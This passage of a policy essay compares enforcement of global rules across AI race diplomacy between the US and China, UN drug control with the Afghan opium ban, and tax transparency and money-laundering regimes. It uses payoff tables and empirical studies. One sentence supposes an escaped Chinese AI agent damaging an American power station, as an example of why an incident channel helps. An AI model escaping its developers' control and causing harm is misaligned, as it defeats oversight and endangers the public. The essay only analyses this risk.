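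The harm done by a haven, a country that doesn't enforce the rule, depends on how countries' efforts combine. Cuts in carbon emissions add up, so other countries' cuts still help if one country does nothing. Other tasks are weakest-link problems, in which everyone is only as safe as the least careful participant makes them. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer gave the example of an island where each citizen maintains the sea wall on their own land, and a flood comes in at the lowest stretch however high the others are.

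Suppose each of the 193 members of the United Nations has a 99 per cent chance of keeping adequate control over a dangerous biological technique, independently of the others. The chance that they all keep control is 0.99^193, or about 14 per cent. If only two countries can use the technique, the chance that both keep control is 98 per cent. A weakest-link problem is therefore much easier when few countries have the necessary equipment and skills. The most advanced AI is close to this position for now because companies in the United States and China build most of the leading models.

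Countries become weak links for different reasons. Some cannot afford inspectors or laboratories, and richer states can pay for these out of self-interest. Others profit from lax rules, as the countries that register foreign ships do, and paying for their inspectors would not remove the motive. Outside pressure can work on a small country with lax rules that depends on its neighbours' trade, but it is much less likely to work on a great power.

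### A game between two states

A simple game shows why two powerful states might both do something that neither wants. Suppose each can either restrain its development of a dangerous technology or race ahead. The first number in each cell is the value of the outcome to state A, and the second is the value to state B.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

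If state B restrains, state A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by restraining. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both restrained. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A promise to restrain does not help, because each state would gain by breaking it whether or not the other kept its word.

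A penalty can change the result. As in Stigler's account of deterrence, its effect depends on its size F multiplied by the chance d of detection. Racing gains a state exactly one point whatever the other state does, so restraint is the better choice when dF is greater than 1. A penalty of just over 1.1 is enough if the chance of detection is 90 per cent, but it has to exceed 5 if the chance is 20 per cent.

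The best and worst outcomes in the table are only 3 points apart, so a penalty of 5 would have to hurt a state more than falling from the best outcome to the worst. If no available penalty is larger than 3, the chance of detection must be above one in three.

### Who could punish a great power?

No court or police force can impose a penalty of 5 on the United States or China, and either country can veto UN Security Council action. Enforcement is therefore left to other states, which in practice mostly means the United States and China penalizing each other.

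The rival can threaten to start racing too. Compared with continued restraint, a state that cheats in a repeated game gains one point per round until the other finds out, then loses one point per round if both race for ever. With a detection chance of d in each round, restraint is the better choice if a state values the next round at least 1/(1 + d) times as much as the present one. That threshold is 50 per cent if detection is certain and about 83 per cent if the chance of detection is 20 per cent. Patient governments could meet either threshold without an outside authority. But the threat only works if there will be later rounds. A government that expects the first country to build superintelligent AI to win a permanent advantage might cheat once and not worry about retaliation.

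Countries could also use trade to penalize violations. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that China will not accept an agreement to slow AI development if it would stay permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to win a deal that binds both countries. China earns a great deal from trade, so the threat could be large. But cutting trade also hurts the country that does it, and Beijing might doubt that Washington would persist. A mutual agreement would also need a threat against the United States. China has some means of making one, and it restricted rare-earth exports during the 2025 tariff dispute. Each country would have to be willing to damage its own economy over a violation that the other would probably deny.

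But the payoffs in the table may be wrong, because they assume that winning the race is the best outcome. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each state. With the payoffs above, that would be false in a single round. But if the winner might lose control of its own system, racing while the other state holds back could be worth 2.5 instead of 4. Restraint would then be the best response to restraint, since 3 is more than 2.5, and racing would still be the best response to racing, since 2 is more than 1. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

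Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, writes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. Wagman proposes that the United States and China agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing more AI research by itself or an unusual rise in the use of computing power. Both countries would slow or pause specified kinds of development if the signs appeared. Wagman thinks perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating detectable, with consequences serious enough that compliance is worthwhile. Martin and Kelly argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that states can constrain development in ways that independent auditors could check. How well inspectors could verify such limits depends largely on whether they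 can track AI chips.

The game the two governments are playing depends partly on what their leaders believe. If they think losing control is a remote possibility, they face the prisoner's dilemma and need penalties, but if they think it likely, reassurance may be enough. If only one leader takes the danger seriously, however, that leader cannot rely on the other's restraint.

### What the United States and China had agreed by December 2026

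The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but as of early December 2026 they had announced no limits on training AI models, no inspections and no penalties. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

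Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said more specifically that the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. By contrast, the White House's written account of a meeting between Xi and President Biden in November 2024 recorded that both leaders wanted humans to control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

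An unwritten promise is harder to enforce because either side can later deny its terms. Even the written statements only describe what leaders said, and a state could ignore them without breaking a treaty.

Talks can still be useful without a binding limit. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, wrote before the September summit that neither country was ready to slow down but that they had plenty to discuss. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) also argues that the two can make the race safer without trusting each other. An incident channel, for example, would help if an escaped Chinese AI agent damaged an American power station. Both governments would benefit from establishing quickly that it was not an attack, so neither would need the threat of a penalty to use the channel. But such a channel does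 little about a state that races deliberately.

### When one company slows down

In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development of the most advanced AI. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations explains in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* why the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. Like the two states in the game, each company might prefer a general slowdown but would lose ground by slowing alone.

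Anthropic slowed down a little on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, its chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making the model reliably do what its developers intend). Smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

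Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the delay. The figure comes from a model, but one would expect a small effect when other companies keep working and the company that pauses continues much of its own research.

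The estimate measures only the time the delay gives the rest of the world. Anthropic's engineers also get six more weeks to secure and test one model, which could prevent an accident even if no competitor slows down. If every leading developer stopped for the same six weeks, the rest of the world would presumably gain much more time, but Anthropic cannot make its American competitors stop, and the United States government has no jurisdiction to enforce a pause on companies in China.

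## What does international drug control show?

More than 180 states have joined each of the three main UN drug conventions, so most governments agreed long ago on the basic rule that people may make, trade and use the listed drugs only for medicine and science. Drug control is therefore a test of how well a worldwide rule works once most governments have agreed to it, although enforcement still depends on each country's own police.

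### How the drug conventions work

The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 covers opium, heroin, cocaine and cannabis. A second convention, from 1971, added drugs such as amphetamines, LSD and many tranquillisers. A third, from 1988, requires governments to treat trafficking as a serious crime, extradite suspects or prosecute them at home, and punish the laundering of drug money, which banks now help to detect.

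The first two conventions sort drugs into lists called schedules, each with its own rules. A government or the World Health Organization can propose a new entry. A WHO committee assesses how addictive and harmful the substance is and whether doctors need it, and then a commission of 53 states votes. The process usually takes many months and deals with one named substance at a time. A chemist who slightly alters a listed molecule can sell the result without breaking the international rules until the commission votes to list it too, although some countries ban whole chemical families.

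The 1988 convention also covers precursors, the chemicals used to make drugs. Heroin producers need acetic anhydride, but other manufacturers use it for aspirin and cigarette filters, so governments monitor the trade instead of banning it. An exporting country can notify the importing country before a shipment leaves, which gives officials time to check the buyer. Illicit producers often respond to these controls by changing the recipe. When Mexico restricted pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine ingredient, in the 2000s, traffickers there switched to making methamphetamine from other chemicals.

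The International Narcotics Control Board, a panel of thirteen experts, monitors compliance. Governments tell the board each year how much of each narcotic drug their patients will need, and it compares these estimates with the legal trade. If a government breaks the rules, the board can ask for an explanation, criticise the government publicly and recommend that other countries stop trading in controlled drugs with it. But the board has no police and cannot enter a country uninvited. This system works much better on licensed companies, which keep records and have a business to lose, than on smugglers.

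### More users, more drugs and more cocaine

About 331 million people used drugs in 2024, 34 per cent more than a decade earlier, partly because the world's population grew. Pajhwok Afghan News' *Global drug use increase, synthetic drugs pose new threats* (2026) puts the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used drugs at 6.2 per cent, up about a fifth from 5.2 per cent ten years earlier. Chloé Carpentier, who leads research at the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), said at a United Nations (2026) presentation that better data also explain part of the increase.

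Chemists have kept ahead of the international lists of controlled drugs. UNODC's *World Drug Report 2026* (2026) counts 755 new psychoactive substances on the market in 2024, including 118 reported for the first time. These substances are outside international control but may be as dangerous as the drugs on the lists. Many disappear within a year or so. Carpentier said their total harm has so far been limited because none is as widely used as the controlled drugs, but she warned that new synthetic opioids could change this.

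Cocaine production was nearly five times as high in 2024 as ten years earlier, because farmers planted more coca and producers got more cocaine from each hectare. Police and customs officers seize a lot of cocaine, and nearly two-thirds of seizures happen in South America, before the drug reaches its main foreign markets. Smugglers respond by changing their routes. Carpentier described a clear shift in 2024 from the big North Sea ports of Belgium, the Netherlands and Germany to smaller ports in France, Portugal and Spain, where the risk of interception may be lower.

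Dividing the weight of seized cocaine by the weight produced overstates the share that police stop, because production estimates refer to pure cocaine, while police also weigh the powders that dealers mix in. Suppose producers make 1,000 tonnes of pure cocaine and police seize 500 tonnes of powder. If the powder is 80 per cent pure, police have stopped 40 per cent of production, but if it is 40 per cent pure, only 20 per cent.

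Intercepting a larger share of drugs may not reduce supply if production also rises. If police stop 20 of 100 tonnes produced, 80 tonnes get through. If production then rises fivefold to 500 tonnes, police would have to stop 84 per cent of it to keep the amount that gets through at 80 tonnes.

### The Afghan opium ban

For decades, Afghanistan was the world's largest source of illegal opium, the raw material of heroin. The Taliban took power in August 2021 and banned poppy growing in April 2022, though they let farmers harvest the crop already in the ground. UNODC's *Afghanistan Opium Survey 2025* (2025) estimates that the area under poppy fell from 232,000 hectares in 2022 to 10,800 in 2023, and was 10,200 in 2025. In Helmand, previously the main growing province, it fell from about 122,000 hectares to 142 in one year.

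Most farmers obeyed even though it cost them a lot. A hectare of opium in Helmand was worth about $17,000 in 2025, compared with $1,600 for cotton and $800 for wheat. The ban helped keep the price of opium high by making it scarce. In the northeast, attempts to destroy the crop led to protests in which people were hurt or killed.

Compliance with the ban began to weaken in 2026. According to Global Issues' *Afghanistan opium production jumps fivefold as farmers find ways round Taliban ban* (2026), the planted area rose to more than 43,000 hectares, and production rose from about 300 tonnes to just under 1,500. Farmers hid small plots inside cereal fields or walled compounds, and planted at different times so that inspectors would not find all the poppies at once. Opium sold for about $500 a kilogram, down from $570 in 2025 but still more than five times the price before the ban. In *Afghan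 Opium Poppy Cultivation on the Rise*, Bjelica (2026) reports that farmers described debts, water shortages and poor earnings from legal crops.

The planted area was still less than a fifth of its 2022 size. UNODC thinks it is too early to tell whether the increase is temporary, according to ABC News' *UN reports a sharp rise in Afghanistan poppy cultivation* (2026). The Taliban rejected the findings altogether, according to Pajhwok Afghan News' *UNODC reports rise in opium poppy cultivation, production in Afghanistan* (2026).

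Independent observers also disagree about the size of the poppy crop, even though most of it grows in open fields. USIP's *Understanding the Implications of the Taliban's Opium Ban in Afghanistan* compares UNODC's estimates with those of Alcis, a company that analyses satellite images. For 2023, Alcis found 22,693 hectares, more than twice UNODC's figure. For 2024, it found a fall of two-thirds, to 7,382 hectares, while UNODC found a rise of 19 per cent. Cumin can look like poppy in satellite images, so UNODC also checks fields on the ground and compares images from different dates, because farmers harvest poppies before cumin. Satellites cannot show what someone is growing inside a laboratory.

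### Where did the opium growers go?

UNODC calls the movement of a crop after a crackdown the balloon effect, because squeezing a balloon in one place makes it bulge in another. The best evidence of this comes from Pakistan. For *Migrating Poppy Cultivation*, Bjelica and Himmat interviewed three Afghan farmers who had moved to Balochistan province after the ban. One said he went with twelve other men from his village. Another said the rent for the land he farmed had risen from 70,000 rupees to 1.3 million in a year. Rich opium traders often rented the land and paid for the farmers' journey.

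Poppy cultivation also shifted to Pakistan after an earlier Taliban ban in 2000. The area under poppy there grew from 213 hectares in 2001 to 6,703 in 2003. The current shift may already be larger. Lok Sujag's *Is poppy cultivation making Balochistan 'a new Afghanistan'?* cites an Alcis survey that found 20,015 acres (about 8,100 hectares) of poppy in just two areas of Balochistan. Mansfield (2026), in *The return of the Golden Crescent?*, also reports large, drip-irrigated poppy plots in southeastern Iran, where farmers from southwestern Afghanistan play a significant role in cultivation.

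Pakistan has joined all three drug conventions, but Bjelica and Himmat's interviewees said that local officials in Balochistan let poppies grow and asked for bribes before the harvest. The province is therefore a haven for poppy growing, even though Pakistani law forbids it.

It is much less certain whether the ban also moved production to Myanmar. The table combines the Afghan figures with those in UNODC's *Myanmar Opium Survey 2025* (2025).

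| Year | Poppy in Afghanistan (hectares) | Poppy in Myanmar (hectares) | Opium from Myanmar (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 177,000 | 30,200 | 423 |
| 2022 | 232,000 | 40,100 | 795 |
| 2023 | 10,800 | 47,100 | 1,080 |
| 2024 | 12,800 | 45,200 | 995 |
| 2025 | 10,200 | 53,100 | 1,010 |

Almost two-thirds of Myanmar's increase came in 2022, before the Afghan crop collapsed. Myanmar's army had seized power in 2021, and the civil war that followed left many farmers with few ways to earn money other than growing poppy. Delphine Schantz, who heads UNODC's work in Southeast Asia and the Pacific, said that the conflict, the need to survive and rising prices were drawing farmers to the crop (Mishra, 2025, *Myanmar*).

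The Myanmar survey lists changes in the regional opiate market as a possible cause, alongside the war. Prices are the best reason to suspect that the Afghan ban contributed. Dry opium in Myanmar rose from $131 a kilogram in 2021 to $365 in 2025, although farmers were producing more than twice as much. Higher output would normally lower the price, so buyers who could no longer get Afghan opium may have pushed it up. But the survey also suggests that fighting caused local shortages, which would also raise prices, so it is plausible but unproven that the ban shifted production to Myanmar.

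Even if the ban caused all of Myanmar's increase, that would replace only about a tenth of the opium that Afghanistan stopped producing. Traffickers filled much of the gap from stockpiles. Carpentier said in June 2026 that the stockpiles would probably last until the end of the year, and that she expected a major shortage of opiates in 2027. In most European markets with data, the price of heroin per pure gram had already doubled between 2022 and 2024.

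### Replacing one drug with another

A shortage of heroin may lead people to take more dangerous drugs, such as nitazenes. These are synthetic opioids, and some are stronger than fentanyl, the drug behind many overdose deaths in North America. Western and central Europe, a major market for Afghan heroin, has seen more nitazene seizures and hundreds of deaths since late 2022. Drink and Drugs News' *Global opioid market at a 'turning point', says UNODC* (2026) reports that the move from plant-based to synthetic opioids could be permanent. Synthetic drugs are harder to detect, because making them requires no fields of crops and a small package can contain many doses.

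But these deaths began while traffickers were still selling stockpiled Afghan opium, so a heroin shortage is unlikely to explain the first ones. The new drugs would have attracted some dealers anyway because they are cheap to make and easy to smuggle.

The Taliban also banned methamphetamine, with much less success. At the end of 2024, authorities within 3,000 kilometres of Afghanistan were seizing it about 50 per cent more often than in the third quarter of 2021, and the average seizure was more than twice as heavy. The price inside Afghanistan fell. UNODC can't yet tell whether Afghans were making more methamphetamine or importing it.

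There are signs of a similar change in the Middle East, where Captagon, an illegal drug containing amphetamine, came mainly from Syria. After Syria's government fell at the end of 2024, the new authorities dismantled large laboratories. Carpentier said some users may be switching to methamphetamine, which has similar effects.

### Arrests, executions and untreated pain

About 5.9 million people had formal contact with the criminal justice system over drug offences in 2024. Prosecutors charged 3.7 million people, and courts convicted about 2.2 million. IDPC's *Documenting failure, avoiding solutions* (2026), a commentary by a network of groups campaigning for drug reform, notes that 63 per cent of the 5.9 million came to police attention for using drugs or possessing them for personal use. That is about 3.7 million people, or roughly one user in 90, so the police disrupt millions of lives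 each year while leaving nearly all users alone.

Some governments go much further. IDPC reports that 35 countries keep the death penalty for drug offences and that reported executions reached a record high in 2025. It also says that the American military has killed more than 200 people in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific on mere suspicion of trafficking. They were killed without trial. A government with enough military power can use force far beyond its borders, but that does not give it legal jurisdiction there.

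Drug control can also harm patients. Opioid painkillers remain extremely scarce in most low- and middle-income countries, even for people who are dying. Carpentier attributed this to cost, supply problems, a lack of training and fear of addiction, so drug laws are only part of the explanation. The conventions were meant to guarantee medical supplies as well as prevent abuse, but they have secured those supplies mainly for rich countries.

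### Would more people use drugs without the conventions?

The International Drug Policy Consortium (IDPC) sees growing drug use and production as compelling evidence that punitive drug control has failed. It wants governments to stop punishing users and to consider legal, regulated sales. It counts 69 jurisdictions in 39 countries that have decriminalised drug use or possession in some form, and says more than 380 million people live where some non-medical cannabis is legal. An expert panel is reviewing the UN's drug-control system.

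Defenders of prohibition can reply that a rise in drug use does not show what would have happened without the ban. Tobacco is legal almost everywhere, and more than a billion people use it, over three times as many as use illegal drugs. Culture and advertising explain part of that difference, but legal products are also easier to find and usually cheaper than they would be under a ban. Carpentier traced the start of the North American opioid crisis to aggressive marketing and overprescription of legal painkillers, which suggests that wider legal supply can do great harm.

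The same crisis also gives reformers an argument, because many of the later deaths came from illegal fentanyl of unknown strength. They can also point out that "prohibition" combines two policies, and that a government can stop arresting people for possession while still pursuing those who produce and sell drugs. Tobacco supports restrictions on sellers but is not much of a reason to imprison users. The global totals can't show how many people would use drugs under either policy, since there is no comparable world without the conventions.

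### How close is the comparison with dangerous technology?

Drugs are in several ways harder to control than a technology that only a few companies or states can make. Hundreds of millions of people want them, farmers and small laboratories in many countries can supply them, and a user who cannot get one drug can often take another. When police arrest a dealer or destroy a crop, the price rises, which gives others a reason to start selling. Pandemic weapons have no comparable mass market, so arresting one maker would not give others a financial reason to start.

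A drug sale also has a willing buyer and seller, neither of whom wants to call the police. But a person who tries to build a weapon of mass destruction may alarm colleagues, relatives or suppliers, who have strong reasons to report it.

Societies can survive failures of drug control. The Taliban cut opium production by about 95 per cent, a success that few police forces could match, but the remaining 5 per cent, 296 tonnes in 2025, was enough to make between 22 and 34 tonnes of heroin. If a single violation of a technology rule could kill millions, enforcers might have to stop 99.99 per cent of violations. Even one district where officials take bribes to ignore the rule, as they do in parts of Balochistan, could defeat it.

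How far the lessons of drug control apply therefore depends on the technology. Highly enriched uranium is much easier to control than heroin because it is expensive to make, few people want it, and no household product can replace it. A dangerous biological technique that thousands of small laboratories could use would be closer to synthetic drugs, though with far fewer willing customers. Advanced AI shares features with both uranium and synthetic drugs. Only a few companies can train the most capable models, but a great many people want to use them, and open-weight models are easy to pass on. People can also copy a downloaded model indefinitely, whereas a stockpile of opium shrinks as it is consumed.

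## What do tax and money-laundering rules show?

A Danish tax inspector cannot inspect the records of a bank in Singapore, so for decades a rich Dane could keep money there with little risk of discovery. Foreign accounts are legal, but the owner normally owes tax at home on the interest and dividends. Before the reforms of the 2010s, more than 90 per cent of offshore financial wealth escaped the tax authorities (Parrinello, 2026, *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?*). Governments have since reduced that share considerably, mainly by making banks report on their customers.

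### How governments broke bank secrecy

During the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, the G20 countries made each tax haven sign at least twelve treaties promising to answer other governments' questions about bank customers. But a tax office had to suspect a particular person before it could ask, and it rarely had grounds to suspect the owner of a secret account. *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) found that tax evaders shifted deposits to havens that had no treaty with their own country instead of bringing the money home, so the least cooperative havens gained business. An earlier EU scheme for sharing data on interest income had failed similarly because depositors moved their money to havens outside the EU, according to *Lost in Information* (Alstadsæter, Casi and colleagues, 2023). This is displacement, the movement of a banned activity to another place, product or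 method, as when Afghan poppy farmers moved to Balochistan.

In 2010 the United States passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which requires foreign banks to report their American customers' accounts to the American tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). If a bank refuses, American payers must withhold 30 per cent of certain payments to it, as the IRS's *FATCA information for U.S. financial institutions and entities* explains. Suppose a Swiss bank earns $2 million a year from Americans who want secrecy and receives $500 million a year in American interest and dividends. Refusing to report could cost it $150 million a year.

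The American financial system is a chokepoint, a service with few suppliers through which an activity must pass. Almost all financial institutions agreed to report under the American tax law FATCA, according to *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World* (Boas, Johannesen and colleagues, 2026). American officials did not need to search offices abroad. Governments signed agreements with Washington about transferring the information, and these eventually covered 113 countries. The expected revenue was modest, however. The Congressional Research Service's *The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA)* compares a forecast of $1 billion a year by 2019 with about $40 billion a year of international tax evasion.

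Other rich countries then demanded the same information about their own residents. The G20 endorsed automatic exchange in September 2013, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published the Common Reporting Standard in 2014. Under the standard, banks identify accounts that belong to non-residents, including many held through private companies, and report the balances and income to their own tax authority. That authority sends the data to the customers' home countries once a year. The first exchanges were in 2017, and Switzerland joined in 2018. By 2025, the system included 125 tax administrations. In 2024 they exchanged data on more than 171 million accounts containing nearly €13 trillion, according to the OECD's *Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes* (2025).

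The United States, the world's largest financial centre, has not joined the standard and relies on FATCA instead. Alstadsæter and colleagues list its absence among the loopholes that people exploit. Congress passed a law to create a national register of the people behind shell companies, but the Treasury severely curtailed it, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges*.

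### Why make banks do the reporting?

Intermediaries are banks and other go-betweens that must by law check and report on their customers. In Denmark, people evade tax on less than 1 per cent of the income that domestic employers and banks report, but on about 40 per cent of income from self-employment, where the tax office relies largely on what people declare themselves. A large bank gains little by lying for one customer and risks a penalty. The tax office can also compare the bank's figure with the customer's, and inspecting a few thousand banks is easier than inspecting millions of taxpayers.

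Reporting works less well across borders. Boas and colleagues found that Danes evaded tax on at least 16 per cent of the foreign interest and dividends that banks reported in 2019. Denmark cannot easily audit or fine a bank in Singapore, and Singapore collects no extra tax by doing so for Denmark. About a quarter of the foreign banks that report to Denmark, nearly all of them small, send reports that the tax office can never match to a person. A domestic bank that did this would probably have to fix its reports.

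### What happened to Denmark's hidden wealth?

Boas and colleagues obtained every report that foreign banks sent to Denmark, about 650,000 a year, and matched them to records of the population's income, wealth and international bank transfers. They looked for three changes.

The largest response to the new rules was that people brought money home from tax havens. The researchers compared transfers people received from their own haven accounts with transfers from other people's haven accounts, such as wages and fees, which the rules gave nobody a reason to change. The two moved together from 2005 to 2012. After the G20's announcement in 2013, transfers from people's own accounts rose by about 150 per cent relative to the others, almost entirely because of the richest 1 per cent of taxpayers. The number of Danes who reported foreign financial income also tripled, although most of the new declarations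 concerned small accounts.

Third, the tax office could now find evasion in audits. It audited 543 of a group of 3,655 people whose foreign banks had reported at least 5,000 kroner more income than the people themselves had declared. The results imply that 78 per cent of the group had declared too little. But among the hundred people with the largest gaps, only about 45 per cent had. Many of the other gaps came from mistakes by banks or from income that taxpayers had entered in the wrong box.

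The table shows what happened to the 30 billion kroner that the researchers estimate Danes would otherwise have kept hidden in foreign accounts in their own names.

| Outcome by 2019 | Share of the wealth |
|---|---|
| Owners brought it back to Denmark | 44% |
| Owners left it abroad but declared it | 20% |
| Bank reports made it visible, though most was still untaxed | 12% |
| Still out of reach | 24% |

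The new system closed 67 per cent of the gap, including the evasion that the audits corrected, and more audits could close another 9 per cent. The statistical uncertainty allows anything from 56 to 95 per cent. The evidence about wealth that Danes held through companies is more limited, but it suggests a change of similar size.

The researchers also estimated how often foreign banks failed to send a report. They found 20,383 people who had moved money to or from their own foreign account in two consecutive years. Those accounts must have existed in between, so banks should have reported them. The tax office could match a report to only 48 per cent of these people, compared with 68 per cent of all reports on individuals. If reports on people in the sample were as easy to match as other reports, banks failed to report on (68 − 48)/68, or about 30 per cent, of them. The unreported accounts seem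 to have been smaller, with 17 per cent of the money.

Boas, Johannesen and colleagues (2024) warned in *The Compliance Effects of Automatic Information Exchange* that poorer countries might benefit less than Denmark, which has a well-funded tax office. Later studies in France, South Africa and Colombia also found large improvements. The EU Tax Observatory's *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* estimates that offshore evasion worldwide has fallen to about a third of its former level, but this estimate relies heavily on the Danish result, so it is not independent confirmation.

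### Shell companies and weak havens

Tax havens report about 40 per cent less wealth under the standard than they are estimated to hold. In *Did Automatic Exchange of Information End Bank Secrecy?*, Boas, Collin and colleagues found that coverage ranged from 38 to 93 per cent among the countries with the most detailed data, though reporting was improving.

Companies account for much of the problem. Parrinello reports that tax authorities could match 82 to 96 per cent of the accounts that people held directly. This is higher than in the Danish study, which used 2019 data and accepted only near-certain matches. But Denmark and Britain could match only about 60 per cent of "passive entities" (companies that mostly hold money) to their owners. In a sample of 16 countries, companies and other entities held only 3 per cent of the reported accounts but 48 per cent of the wealth. About half of that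 wealth belonged to "active" businesses, whose owners the bank does not have to identify. The customer declares whether a company is active, and the bank must check, but it may be reluctant to challenge the declaration and risk losing the customer.

Leaked records from a bank on the Isle of Man show other ways to escape reporting. The rules allowed the bank to leave 81 per cent of the relevant wealth for funds, trust companies and other small firms to report. Some clients controlled the firm that was supposed to report on them. In *When Bankers Become Informants*, Bomare and Collin (2025) found that foreign authorities received reports on only half of the wealth that the bank itself had to report. Loopholes accounted for another 32 per cent of that wealth, and the bank apparently failed to report the rest. Some of the clients most at risk had already closed their accounts.

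Other people bought things the standard does not cover. About 9 per cent of the money that left havens between 2013 and 2016, some $45 billion, went into British property. Some countries also sell citizenship, for as little as $100,000, and this can lead a bank to send its report on the buyer to the wrong government. By January 2026, 76 countries had promised to exchange data on crypto-assets, but only 26 had promised to do so for property.

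Governments can also join the standard and then enforce it badly. Alstadsæter and colleagues studied transfers to Norway from bank accounts in 41 havens. They concentrated on accounts whose direct owner was in a second haven, such as a Swiss account belonging to a Cayman company, because tax evaders often hide behind such chains. Once reporting began, these transfers rose by up to 73 per cent from havens that enforced the standard strictly, but did not rise from those that enforced it weakly. Other differences between havens could explain part of this result, though it persisted when the researchers left out the richest countries. The country receiving the reports also mattered. Deposits in havens fell almost twice as much for countries with highly digital tax offices as for countries with less digital ones.

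### The 15 per cent minimum tax

Companies can also use havens legally, by recording their profits where taxes are low. In 2021 more than 140 countries and territories endorsed a minimum tax of 15 per cent on the profits of large multinationals. If such a company earns $100 million in a haven that taxes it at 5 per cent, it owes another $10 million, ignoring various deductions. The haven can collect this through a domestic top-up tax. If it does not, the country where the parent company is based can, and if neither does, other countries where the group operates can.

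Under this design, a haven that refuses to take part gives up tax revenue to other governments. Speck (2026) notes in *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda now expect large tax windfalls, despite earlier fears that companies would leave. Speck asks whether governments will compete for companies in other ways, such as tax incentives.

Exemptions have weakened the tax. The EU Tax Observatory calculated that they had halved the expected revenue even before the largest was agreed. The largest came in June 2025, when the G7 agreed to exempt groups with an American parent from both rules that let other countries collect missing tax, as Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026) explains. The justification was that American law already taxes their profits enough. Congress had been considering higher taxes on investors from countries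 that applied such rules to American companies. In January 2026 the OECD announced that 147 jurisdictions had accepted the exemption, for which only the United States then qualified, according to RSM, an accounting network.

American groups must still pay a tax haven's own top-up tax, as the accounting firm EY (2026) points out. But if the haven has none, other governments can no longer collect the difference from an American group, though they can from a French one. The campaigners Milin and Georges, in *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, prefer this compromise to abandoning the tax. Washington used the leverage of the American market to press foreign banks to report, which helped end bank secrecy, and later to win the exemption for its own companies.

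### How money-laundering rules work

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body in Paris, sets the international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. More than 200 jurisdictions have adopted them to some degree. Experts from other governments review each country's laws and results, and FATF publishes a list of countries with serious weaknesses. FATF cannot fine a country or arrest anyone, but foreign banks tend to examine business with a listed country more closely or turn it away, which gives its government a reason to improve. In October 2025, FATF took Burkina Faso, Mozambique, Nigeria and South Africa off its monitoring list after they completed the reforms it requested (FATF, 2025).

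Banks do most of the daily work of enforcing money-laundering rules. They must find out who a customer is and who really owns a company, watch for unusual payments, and report suspicious activity to a national financial intelligence unit. The police can then investigate.

Money-laundering rules have recovered very little money. The Royal Gazette, a Bermudian newspaper, cites an estimate by Interpol and UNODC that governments confiscate less than 1 per cent of criminal proceeds. FATF (2025) rates more than 80 per cent of jurisdictions as having low or moderate effectiveness at recovering assets. Even so, the checks may discourage some crime or help detectives identify a gang. But cocaine production grew almost fivefold in a decade, so the rules have not cut off the trade's money.

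Tax reporting is easier than reporting money laundering, because a bank knows an account's balance and the tax office can compare the income with a tax return. To report money laundering, bank staff have to guess why someone made a payment. *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders* (2026) points out that suspicious behaviour often has no stable definition in advance. A simple rule might flag every large cash deposit, including those from honest shopkeepers. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025) cites false-positive rates above 95 per cent for systems based on such rules, and below 3 per cent for an experimental machine-learning system. In banking, the false-positive rate usually means the share of alerts that turn out to be harmless, so at 95 per cent staff examine 19 innocent customers for each suspicious one.

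Machine learning could reduce that burden, but it may make the reasons for suspicion harder to understand. A customer flagged under a fixed rule can learn which act caused the alert, but a machine-learning system may flag a pattern across many ordinary payments that even the bank may only partly understand.

The checks cost money, and banks have little reason to spend it on customers who bring in small fees. Some banks refuse whole groups of customers, such as money-transfer firms or charities that work in war zones, a practice known as de-risking. Boas and colleagues estimated that automatic tax reporting in Denmark raised at least 7.7 times what it cost the tax office and banks. Such a ratio is much harder to calculate for money-laundering rules because nobody knows how much crime they prevent.

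### The loss of financial privacy

Under the old treaties, a government needed a reason to ask about someone's account, whereas automatic exchange also sends it data on honest customers.

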